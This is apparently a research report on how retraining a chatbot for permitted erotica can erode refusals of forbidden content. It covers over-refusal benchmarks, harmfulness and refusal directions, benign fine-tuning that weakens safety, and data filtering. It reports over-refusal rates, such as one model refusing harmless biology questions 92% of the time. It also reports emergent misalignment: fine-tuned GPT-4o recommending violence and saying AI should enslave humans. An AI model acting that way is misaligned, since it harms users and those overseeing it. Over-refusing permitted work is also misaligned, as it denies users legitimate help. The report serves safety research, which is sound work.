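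GPT-4o's score doesn't mean that it would write erotica, which OpenAI's draft rules prohibited when the company released the model in May 2024. Cui and colleagues instructed a model to write their test requests without fictional framing, so the sexual category has few, if any, requests for love scenes. None of XSTest's ten prompt types is about sexual content. A model could therefore do well on both benchmarks and still refuse every request for permitted erotica.

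By 2026, leading models had almost stopped failing XSTest but still refused many harmless requests in newer tests. One of these is *FalseReject* (2025), which also includes suitable answers so that developers can use it for training. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models in August 2026. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused in its written answer:

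| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The table leaves out requests that a separate classifier blocked. For Claude Opus 5, a classifier blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench requests, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Retraining a model would not remove these blocks.

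Jordan also found that counting typical refusal phrases was misleading. By that method, GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of all the requests in the study, including harmful ones, but two judge models classified only the same 20.9% as refusals. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Someone testing an erotic chatbot would have to check the whole answer, because a forbidden scene could follow an apology.

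Over-refusal remains especially common in some sensitive fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless questions about biological research 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 42% of the time, though this part of the test had only 12 questions, each asked five times. Sexual content involving minors also seems to trigger over-refusal. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that process images and text, found that child sexual exploitation was one of two categories that triggered the strongest refusals in nearly all model families. GPT-5 and Gemini were oversensitive to this category.

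Some caution there is deliberate, and most developers would prefer it to the opposite error. But it could also lead a model to refuse permitted erotica. For example, a model that reacted to the mention of school would refuse to write a love scene between adults if a 30-year-old character remembered their school days beforehand.

### How models represent harmfulness and refusal

A model that wrongly refuses a request may have failed to recognise it as harmless, or it may have represented the request as harmless internally and refused anyway. Researchers can investigate which happened by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They treat these numbers as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to a property, such as whether a request is harmful.

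Earlier research had found a single direction that largely controls whether a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for harmfulness. Many researchers had assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which is also explained in a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes some formatting after the request. The activations were grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. Some harmless requests that the model refused were in the harmless group at the first point, which might explain why Llama 2 mentioned the video game and still refused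 to answer.

Both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish them. They gave models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". The models tended to answer "Certainly" when the researchers shifted their activations towards harmfulness, but generally still answered "No" when the shift was towards refusal.

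A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the second direction might not represent refusal. The researchers replied that the direction seems to work shallowly, by making typical refusal words more likely. This weakens the claim that models have a general concept of refusing, but not the evidence for a separate harmfulness signal.

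Later studies also found this separation between harmfulness and refusal in newer models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined GPT-OSS, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has made public. The harmfulness signal clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with their averages about five standard deviations apart. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

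*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multilingual model. Models process text in a series of layers, and in this model harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart around the ninth layer. The changes that accompanied a refusal grew much larger in later layers and were nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness and proposes a training method that links the two directions more closely.

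The low cosines are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. They show that the directions differ, but not what each one does. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they changed each signal and measured the effect on the model's answers.

For adult mode, the findings suggest that a model could refuse permitted erotica even if its activations represented the request as harmless. Retraining might then mostly involve linking the decision to refuse to information the model already has. But the experiments compared harmful and harmless requests in general, so they don't establish that a model's harmfulness signal separates a consensual love scene from a non-consensual one. Explicit content of any kind might register as harmful. Researchers could check this with matched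 pairs of scenes that differ in only one fact, such as a character's age.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. A model may therefore represent sexual content and criminal advice as different kinds of harm but refuse both through largely the same mechanism. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harmfulness signal, so a retrained model might write a scene while still representing it as harmful.

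## Why relaxing one refusal can weaken others

Training a model to write permitted erotica can make it less likely to refuse forbidden scenes. Permitted and forbidden requests share most of their wording, and fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for both. If a model refused forbidden scenes mainly because they were sexual, training it to accept sexual requests removes most of what made it refuse those scenes.

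Nobody has published an experiment on adult mode itself, so the evidence comes from other models and mostly from other subjects.

### A toy model of refusal

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. It has three adjustable numbers where a real model has billions, and it gives the probability of a refusal as

$$P(\text{refuse})=\sigma(w_s\,s+w_f\,f+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

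- $s$ is 1 if the request is sexual and 0 if it isn't.
- $f$ is 1 if the request falls into a forbidden category and 0 if it doesn't.
- $w_s$ and $w_f$ are weights that set how strongly each fact pushes the model towards refusing.
- $b$ is a baseline that applies to every request.
- $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns the total into a probability.

Suppose that before adult mode, $w_s=6$, $w_f=1$ and $b=-3$. A request for permitted erotica has a total of 3, so the model refuses it 95% of the time. A forbidden sexual request has a total of 4, so the model refuses it 98% of the time. The model looks fairly safe on forbidden requests, but its refusals depend almost entirely on the requests being sexual.

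Suppose training removes the objection to sexual content by setting $w_s$ to 0. The table shows the result and how large $w_f$ must become to repair it.

| $w_s$ | $w_f$ | Permitted erotica refused | Forbidden requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 0 | 7 | 5% | 98% |
| 0 | 12.2 | 5% | 99.99% |

Blanket refusal had provided little training signal for a large $w_f$, because the original model would have refused 95% of forbidden requests even with $w_f=0$.

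More examples of permitted erotica would not help. In ordinary training, an example changes a weight only if the matching feature is present, and $f$ is 0 in every permitted story. The training would therefore leave the weight on $f$ unchanged and lower $w_s$ and $b$. If each fell by 3, the refusal rates for sexual requests would again be 5% and 12%, but the lower baseline would also reduce refusals on other subjects. Suppose the model had another weight of 7 for requests about weapons. Its refusal rate for those requests would fall from 98% to 73%, although no training example mentioned weapons.

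The developer therefore has to include forbidden requests paired with refusals in the training data. These examples raise $w_f$ quickly at first, because the model fails to refuse most of the requests. Once it refuses 98% of them, it has few errors left to learn from. If $w_f$ were the only weight changing and the learning rate stayed fixed, going from 98% to 99.99% would take about 160 times as long as going from 12% to 98%. Developers can shorten this training by searching for requests that the model still fails to refuse, but those become harder to find as the model improves.

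The toy model is too optimistic because it assumes the language model always recognises forbidden requests. If the language model missed the fact that makes a request forbidden 1% of the time, it would treat those requests as permitted, and no value of $w_f$ could raise the refusal rate for forbidden requests much above 99%.

It may overstate how much refusals of sexual content involving minors would weaken, since OpenAI's models already had a reason to distinguish that content from other sexual content. A small starting $w_f$ is more plausible for incest between adults or for non-consent.

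### Harmless training can erode refusals

Retraining can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

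One pass of training on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Deliberately harmful training data increased harmfulness far more.

Refusals weakened more in some categories than in others, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the more vulnerable. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some categories better than others. If so, a developer can't assume that every forbidden category will weaken by the same amount.

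The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

How much refusals weakened depended heavily on the type of training data. Training the seven main models on Alpaca with a lightweight method weakened refusals in all 21 resulting versions, by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, began answering a request about robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the maths problems. Training on erotica would probably be more like training on Alpaca than on maths, because the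 model would learn to fulfil open-ended writing requests that it used to decline.

The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it missed at most 3% of harmful requests, but just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% in the models with weakened refusals. In the toy model's terms, the information in $f$ was still present but had less influence on the decision to refuse. But the classifier only had to separate harmful requests from everyday ones, not one explicit scene from another.

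Role-play is closer to erotic fiction than general instructions are. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned a model to play 95 characters, which raised its average role-play score from 19.6 to 27.3 but made it less safe. A model that learns to stay in character may be less likely to step out of the story and refuse, which would be a problem for any product that writes erotica interactively.

### Spillover between categories

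Adult mode would have deliberately removed one refusal while keeping others. The closest published test is in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2025), where researchers trained two small open models to stop refusing requests in one area and measured refusals in seven. In one version of the experiment, the models learned from example answers to requests they had previously refused.

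Relaxing Mistral 7B's refusals on cybersecurity had a fairly limited effect on other categories. Its refusal rate for cybersecurity fell from 67% to 7.5%. The rate for a broad category called "safety" also fell, from 94% to 75%, but the rates for the other five categories changed by less than 8 percentage points.

When the target was "safety", refusals fell in every area. The table shows the percentage of requests refused before training, after training, and after training that also included refusals from the other areas. The last percentage comes from the best of several mixtures the researchers tried.

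| Area | Mistral: before | After | With refusals added | Qwen: before | After | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 98.0 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 45.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 34.5 | 85.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |
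| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 30.2 | 53.1 | 41.7 | 21.9 | 44.8 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 35.5 |

Mushtaq and colleagues partly explained the pattern by comparing how Mistral represented the areas before the new training. "Safety" overlapped with all the others, while cybersecurity overlapped mainly with "safety". Refusals weakened most where the overlap was greatest. A permitted love scene and a forbidden one probably overlap more than any of these pairs, because they can share their setting, characters and nearly all their vocabulary.

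Strengthening one kind of refusal can also strengthen others. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested a method meant to make refusal selective. Strengthening Gemma 3 4B's refusals of sexual content raised its refusal rate on sexual test requests from 55% to 95%, but it also raised the rate on crime requests from 64% to 92%. Strengthening refusals in a legal category raised the rate on sexual requests to 95% as well. So a developer who used this method to restore refusals in a forbidden category could make the model refuse permitted erotica again.

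Another study covers a different subject, but its structure is closer to the adult mode problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on behaviour that was right in one context, then tested them in a similar context where it was wrong. One training set had about 1,000 examples that appropriately recommended keeping or sharing data, such as research data that other scientists might need. The test questions were about data that required more protection, such as app users' personal data.

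After training, the models gave bad privacy advice in 11.9% to 31.2% of their answers, up from 0.2% to 2.4%. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause. The models represented the training and test questions similarly, and training shifted those representations in similar directions.

Every training example was acceptable by itself, so a filter that checked examples one at a time would have passed them all. The same could be true of a carefully checked collection of permitted erotica. Bakman and colleagues also found little change on general safety tests, so a developer could miss the problem without a test for the specific context. They deliberately wrote test questions that resembled the training data, so their rates show that the problem can occur, but not how often it usually does. Requests for forbidden sexual content,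 however, would resemble permitted erotica anyway, because both are sexual.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can sometimes change far more than refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, recommended violence to a user who was tired of their husband and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

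Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. When Betley and colleagues instead trained models to comply with harmful requests, those models complied but didn't become broadly malicious. Mushtaq and colleagues use "emergent misalignment" for refusals that weaken in other areas, so the two effects are easy to confuse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats them as related but distinct.

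In another control experiment, the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, and training on the same code did not cause similar misalignment. The researchers infer that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. An adult who requests a love scene and receives one hasn't been deceived or harmed, so training on permitted erotica resembles this control more than the original experiment. The results therefore give little reason to expect that such training would make a model generally malicious.

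At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, then strengthened or weakened individual features to see which affected its behaviour.

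The most influential feature was a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The researchers think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. In their view, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate malicious characters, who are more likely to give such advice and also behave badly in other situations.

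Several of the other influential features were related to fiction, including sarcasm and conflict in fan fiction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly found that role-play and manipulation features became stronger in misaligned models, while refusal features became weaker. Erotic fiction often includes cruel or manipulative characters, so training on it might strengthen some of these features even if every scene were permitted. Nobody appears to have tested this, and writing a villain's dialogue on request is different from advising the user as a villain would.

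Wang and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of good and bad data became misaligned only once 25% of the examples were bad in a health dataset, and 75% in a code dataset. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, before the usual tests detected misalignment. A small amount of forbidden material in an erotica dataset might therefore have effects that a simple test would miss. But these thresholds are for broad misalignment, and a model could learn to write forbidden scenes from a much smaller share of examples.

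Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust or distinctive as it first seemed. *Position* (2026) reports it in 5.88% of samples after training on harmless but varied data, a rate comparable with some results from deliberately bad data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that its results depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data, such as answer length. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original result on GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points.

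*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment varied less across subjects than across tasks, and that it transferred strongly between some tasks, such as giving advice and tutoring. Writing permitted erotica and writing a forbidden scene are the same task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found none that clearly kept misalignment narrower while the model learned its task equally well, so adjusting the schedule alone may not be enough to confine a change to permitted erotica.

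### What can limit the damage

Models do represent some differences between categories of harm. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 11 categories, including adult content and child abuse, in three models. They split each category's harm signal into a part shared with the others and a part specific to that category.

Adding only the adult-content part to harmless requests made all three models more likely to judge the requests harmful. In two of the models, it also caused more refusals than any other category's part did. The part specific to child abuse had a smaller effect on judgements of harm. In principle, a developer could weaken the response to adult content while preserving the shared signal and the part specific to child abuse.

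The separation is incomplete, however. Park and colleagues found that adding the part specific to one category usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. They also compared explicit requests with harmless ones, such as a request for a romantic drama, not with equally explicit forbidden requests.

Adding refusals to the training data is a more practical remedy. In Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment, this almost completely restored Mistral's refusals outside the target area and raised its refusal rate on cybersecurity requests well above the original level. Mistral also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so it had not simply become more cautious about everything. Qwen recovered less, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 71.7% to 63.0%.

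The refusals added to the training data need to address the specific behavior that retraining weakens. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 general safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before retraining. Using 1,000 examples gave no further improvement. Bakman and colleagues found that even 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably prevent bad privacy advice, but about 50 examples of good privacy advice returned bad advice to its original level.

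This is encouraging for adult mode, because OpenAI would have known many of the vulnerable contexts in advance. It could have paired permitted scenes with forbidden ones that differed in a single fact and trained the model to refuse only the forbidden versions. But a list of categories doesn't cover every way a story can reveal someone's age or lack of consent. The original error rate in the privacy experiment also reached 2.4%, which would be far too high for sexual content involving minors.

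Mixing good examples into the training data may also hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of secure and insecure code could still misbehave when a question looked like a programming task. Similarly, a model trained on long erotic stories might refuse short, direct requests for forbidden scenes but write them in the middle of a long story. Testers would need conversations that resemble both the training data and what adults write.

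A change to the training method can also preserve some refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that a model would begin its response with a refusal. Across five models, harmful training lowered this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and a defence applied during training recovered 63% to 83% of the loss. For adult mode, such a defence would have to preserve refusals of forbidden content without preserving the old refusal of erotica that is now permitted.

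Larger models may resist erosion better, but the evidence is mixed. Cao and colleagues used their lightweight training method on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. The versions with weakened refusals answered 23% to 34% of harmful requests at 8 billion weights, 13% to 36% at 14 billion, and 13% to 22% at 32 billion. All three models started between 1% and 3%. The largest model resisted best, but repeating the same training with a different random seed could change a result by as much as 26 percentage points. Emergent misalignment shows the opposite trend in OpenAI's models, with higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker models.

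Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could in principle check a request against the rules before starting a scene, but reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, it became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a different persona. Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen3 models, so their results don't show whether it would have protected the refusals. None of these studies compared how well reasoning and non-reasoning models separate permitted erotica from forbidden scenes.

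### How well this explains the reports about adult mode

Spillover fits The Next Web's account, in which models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios. It also fits the reported trouble with incest, since an incest scene between consenting adults can differ from a permitted scene only in that the characters are related. It fits bestiality less well, because those scenes usually differ more obviously from permitted erotica. Other outlets described difficulty removing illegal material from datasets, which could happen without spillover.

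These experiments mostly involved briefly fine-tuning a finished model, but OpenAI may have trained adult mode differently. It could have returned to an earlier version and repeated the post-training with new rules, so that the model never learned to refuse all erotica. In the toy model, $w_s$ would then have been small from the start. The developers would still have needed enough forbidden examples to raise $w_f$, but they would not have had to remove a general refusal of erotica first.

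The mechanism is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the reports. The problem may be solvable, since targeted refusals sometimes repaired nearly all the measured damage in the experiments. But the experiments were too small to show that a repair was good enough for the most serious category. For example, Cao and colleagues tested each model on 288 harmful requests. Even if a model had refused every one, its true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 1%, which is 100 times the rate that the toy model reaches with $w_f=12.2$.

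## Sexual training data and the forbidden material in it

To train a model for adult mode, OpenAI would have needed examples of permitted erotica, along with refusals of similar requests in the forbidden categories to help keep the model from writing that material too. Some retellings of the FT report attributed the company's trouble to datasets that contained illegal material. OpenAI has not disclosed what text it used or planned to use.

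### What the training examples have to contain

A model trained on many erotic stories can continue one, but a chatbot has to respond to what a user asks for. Each fine-tuning example therefore needs a request as well as an answer. If a developer starts from a finished story, a person or a model has to write a request that the story would fulfill. Many examples would also have to be conversations in which the user changes the plot or corrects a detail.

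Refusals are easier to collect in that nobody has to write the forbidden scene, since each example consists of a forbidden request and a short refusal. But a classifier that sorts stories normally learns from examples of forbidden text, which people have to read and label. In Canada and Australia, where the law on child sexual abuse material covers writing, a developer would need legal advice before collecting such text.

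The dataset might not have to be large, since Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with only 6,000 examples. One person spending five minutes on each example could read them all in 500 hours, so a small team could check every one for ages, consent and kinship. A product for millions of adults would need more varied data than that experiment did. With hundreds of thousands of passages, the developer has to rely on classifiers, which will miss some forbidden text.

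### Where the text could come from

Web fiction is the cheapest source and probably the largest. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* asserts that OpenAI's training data already includes romance novels, explicit fan fiction and posts by sex workers on Twitter and Reddit. The article gives no evidence for these items, but a company that trains on the public internet has very likely collected some of them.

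One drawback of training on scraped stories is that the writers haven't agreed to it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, trained an early version on stories scraped from the site ChooseYourStory. According to *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, some of the site's writers were upset to find their stories posted in a public code repository. They later noticed their characters' names turning up suspiciously often in the game.

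Web fiction also includes the forbidden categories, and its labels are unreliable. Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, asks writers to warn readers about rape and underage sex, but lets them decline to use warnings. It has no compulsory warning for incest or bestiality. A developer could discard every story tagged as forbidden content and still keep many forbidden stories that their writers never tagged.

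Nobody seems to have published a count of how much text in a typical erotica collection would break OpenAI's rules. The share surely varies by source, since some sites have whole sections for incest or non-consent and others ban those themes.

Licensing books would give OpenAI permission to train on them, and editors have already improved the prose. But publishers check novels against the law and their own standards, which are looser than OpenAI's, so a licensed book could still contain forbidden scenes. Romance novels also contain many scenes of hesitant consent, which are difficult to label. Some authors would refuse to license erotic novels to a company whose chatbot might compete with them.

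Commissioned writing gives the developer the most control, because writers can follow a detailed brief and produce pairs of requests that differ in a single fact, such as whether two characters are related. At 20 cents a word, 10,000 scenes of 800 words each would cost $1.6 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. The collection would still be narrow, because it would reflect the styles of the writers hired. If the brief also required every scene to open with the characters' ages, the model might learn to rely on that statement and overlook other clues.

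A language model without the usual refusals, such as the helpful-only model that Mu and colleagues trained for comparison, could write the examples for much less money. It might add forbidden elements to a scene unprompted, so its output would need the same filtering as stories from the web. Text from one model also tends to be repetitive, and a second model trained on it would learn the same patterns.

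A developer might also try to make forbidden stories usable by having a model rewrite them with older or unrelated characters, but an experiment in another field suggests caution. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce models' knowledge of biological threats by training them on scientific texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten with false information. This often raised the models' scores on the test of that knowledge. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text was enough to help the models guess the answers. A rewritten story could likewise keep the original's tone and relationships after its characters' stated ages had changed.

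OpenAI also trains on information that users provide. Real conversations would show what adults ask for, but most from before launch would have ended in a refusal or a toned-down scene. They are also private, and people do not expect strangers to read their sexual fantasies.

### What OpenAI says about its filtering

*GPT-5.6* (2026), an OpenAI system card from August, lists three sources of training data: public information on the internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content", for example explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor.

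"Prevent or reduce" implies that some of this material may remain, and it doesn't specify whether OpenAI removes erotica about adults from the bulk text. If OpenAI does, its models have had less erotica to learn from, which would help explain why engineers reportedly found retraining hard. If it removes only the worst material, the models have probably already learned to write erotica, and retraining mostly has to change when they write it.

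Outsiders can't judge how well the filters work. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues observed that several leading developers, including OpenAI, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their bulk training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. OpenAI's August 2026 statement is no more specific.

### How much forbidden text a filter leaves behind

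Suppose a developer has collected one million passages of erotic fiction, and 3% of them, or 30,000, are forbidden. A classifier catches 95% of the forbidden passages and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. It leaves 1,500 forbidden passages in the dataset and discards 48,500 acceptable ones. In general,

$$\text{forbidden passages left}=N\,p\,(1-r),\qquad \text{acceptable passages lost}=N\,(1-p)\,f$$

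- $N$ is the number of passages.
- $p$ is the share that is forbidden.
- $r$ is the share of forbidden passages that the classifier catches.
- $f$ is the share of acceptable passages that it wrongly removes.

Although the classifier sounds accurate, 63% of the 77,000 passages it removes are acceptable, because acceptable passages are so much more common to begin with. The table compares three thresholds, using invented but plausible error rates:

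| Threshold | Forbidden passages caught | Acceptable passages removed | Forbidden passages left | Acceptable passages lost | Forbidden share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 1% | 6,000 | 9,700 | 0.62% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 1,500 | 48,500 | 0.16% |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 300 | 194,000 | 0.04% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one loses about nine acceptable passages for every extra forbidden passage caught, and moving from the middle to the strict one loses about 121. That loss may be worthwhile for catching sexual content involving minors, since a developer can always find more permitted erotica.

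The share of forbidden passages in the original collection matters as much as the classifier. If that share were 20%, the middle threshold would leave 10,000 forbidden passages, or 1.3% of the remaining data. Choosing a cleaner source could therefore help more than improving the filter.

The mistakes would also be systematic. A classifier easily catches a scene that states a character's age as 15, but may miss one that only mentions a school year. The 1,500 passages left in the dataset would therefore be mostly subtle cases, and fine-tuning on them would teach the model to write forbidden content in the cases where it most needs to learn to refuse. The 48,500 discarded passages would probably include many in which adults mention their children or remember their school days. Without these, the model would have fewer chances to learn that such scenes are allowed.

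A second classifier trained on similar examples would tend to miss the same subtle cases as the first. Only 75 forbidden passages would remain if it caught 95% of what the first one missed, but it would catch less than that.

Splitting stories into passages also makes filtering harder, because the fact that makes a scene forbidden may appear in another chapter. The developer could discard a whole story whenever the classifier flags any part of it. But if each story had ten passages, and each passage had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, this would discard about 40% of acceptable stories. The actual share would be smaller because false alarms tend to cluster in the same stories.

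People could review the passages that the classifier flags. At two minutes each, the 77,000 removed at the middle threshold would take about 2,600 hours. This would recover acceptable passages but find none of the 1,500 forbidden ones that the classifier missed among the 923,000 it approved. In a random sample of 1,000 approved passages, a reader would find one or two forbidden ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 was forbidden, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 30,000 and find none.

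O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data for a model with 6.9 billion weights. Software first searched the documents for terms on a blocklist. More than 91% of documents in the main training stage had fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the looser version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

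The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents from that last stage, and adding the classifier reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so the computing power required is not the main obstacle.

A blocklist would work much less well on erotica than on virology. Technical terms from virology are rare in ordinary text, so they separate the documents fairly cleanly at the start. Permitted and forbidden sexual scenes share their sexual vocabulary, and words such as "school" or "brother" appear in countless acceptable stories, so the classifier would have to do nearly all the filtering.

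### Why clean data is not enough

Even if the filter made no mistakes, the model could still write forbidden scenes by combining things it had learned separately. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and much of a chatbot's usefulness depends on it. A model that has read sonnets and dishwasher manuals can write a sonnet about a broken dishwasher, even if its training data contains no such poem. In the same way, a model that knows about erotica and about children or family relationships can combine them.

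Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) warns that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent depictions of children to produce abuse material, so it recommends keeping the two apart in training data. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, developed the guidance with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several technology companies. OpenAI was among the companies that committed to the initiative's principles in April 2024 (Thorn, 2024).

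Thorn's recommendation to separate sexual material from material about children covers images, video and audio, but not text. The detailed version also applies only to developers of open models, who can't add protections to copies other people already have. Thorn asks all developers to detect and remove child sexual exploitation material from their data, and its definition includes some text, such as grooming messages and text that promotes sexual interest in children. But it doesn't ask developers of text chatbots to choose between training on erotica and training on writing about children.

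A general chatbot could hardly follow such a rule anyway. ChatGPT needs to know about children to help parents, teachers and doctors, and it needs to understand family relationships. An image generator trained without photographs of children can still be useful for many purposes, but a language model trained without any text about families would be close to useless. A separate model trained only for erotica might need less of this knowledge, but it would still need a good deal because adult characters have relatives and pasts.

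Researchers don't know exactly when models can recombine concepts, according to Thorn, which cites studies on artificial tasks. One study describes compositional abilities in image models as emerging "multiplicatively". As a rough illustration, a model that handles each of two concepts correctly half the time would handle both together a quarter of the time. At 95% each, it would handle both about 90% of the time. If abilities do combine this way, better models should be better at recombining concepts, including in ways their developers don't want.

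*Deep Ignorance* at first seems more hopeful. Models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats but did as well as unfiltered models on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this, over ten times more than models whose safeguards came from post-training. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid a safeguard added in post-training.

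A model that had never learned to write forbidden scenes would be valuable for adult mode. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found, but it can't easily supply knowledge that a model never acquired. If models could learn these scenes only from a small set of specialised texts, removing those texts from the training data would protect against erotica training spilling over into forbidden content.

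Developers probably don't have to filter forbidden sexual content out of the training data. Two research groups filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of one group's models and found no consistent gain in resistance to harmful fine-tuning. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts found in few documents, but not for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. Writing forbidden sexual content requires no rare facts, so it seems closer to a propensity.

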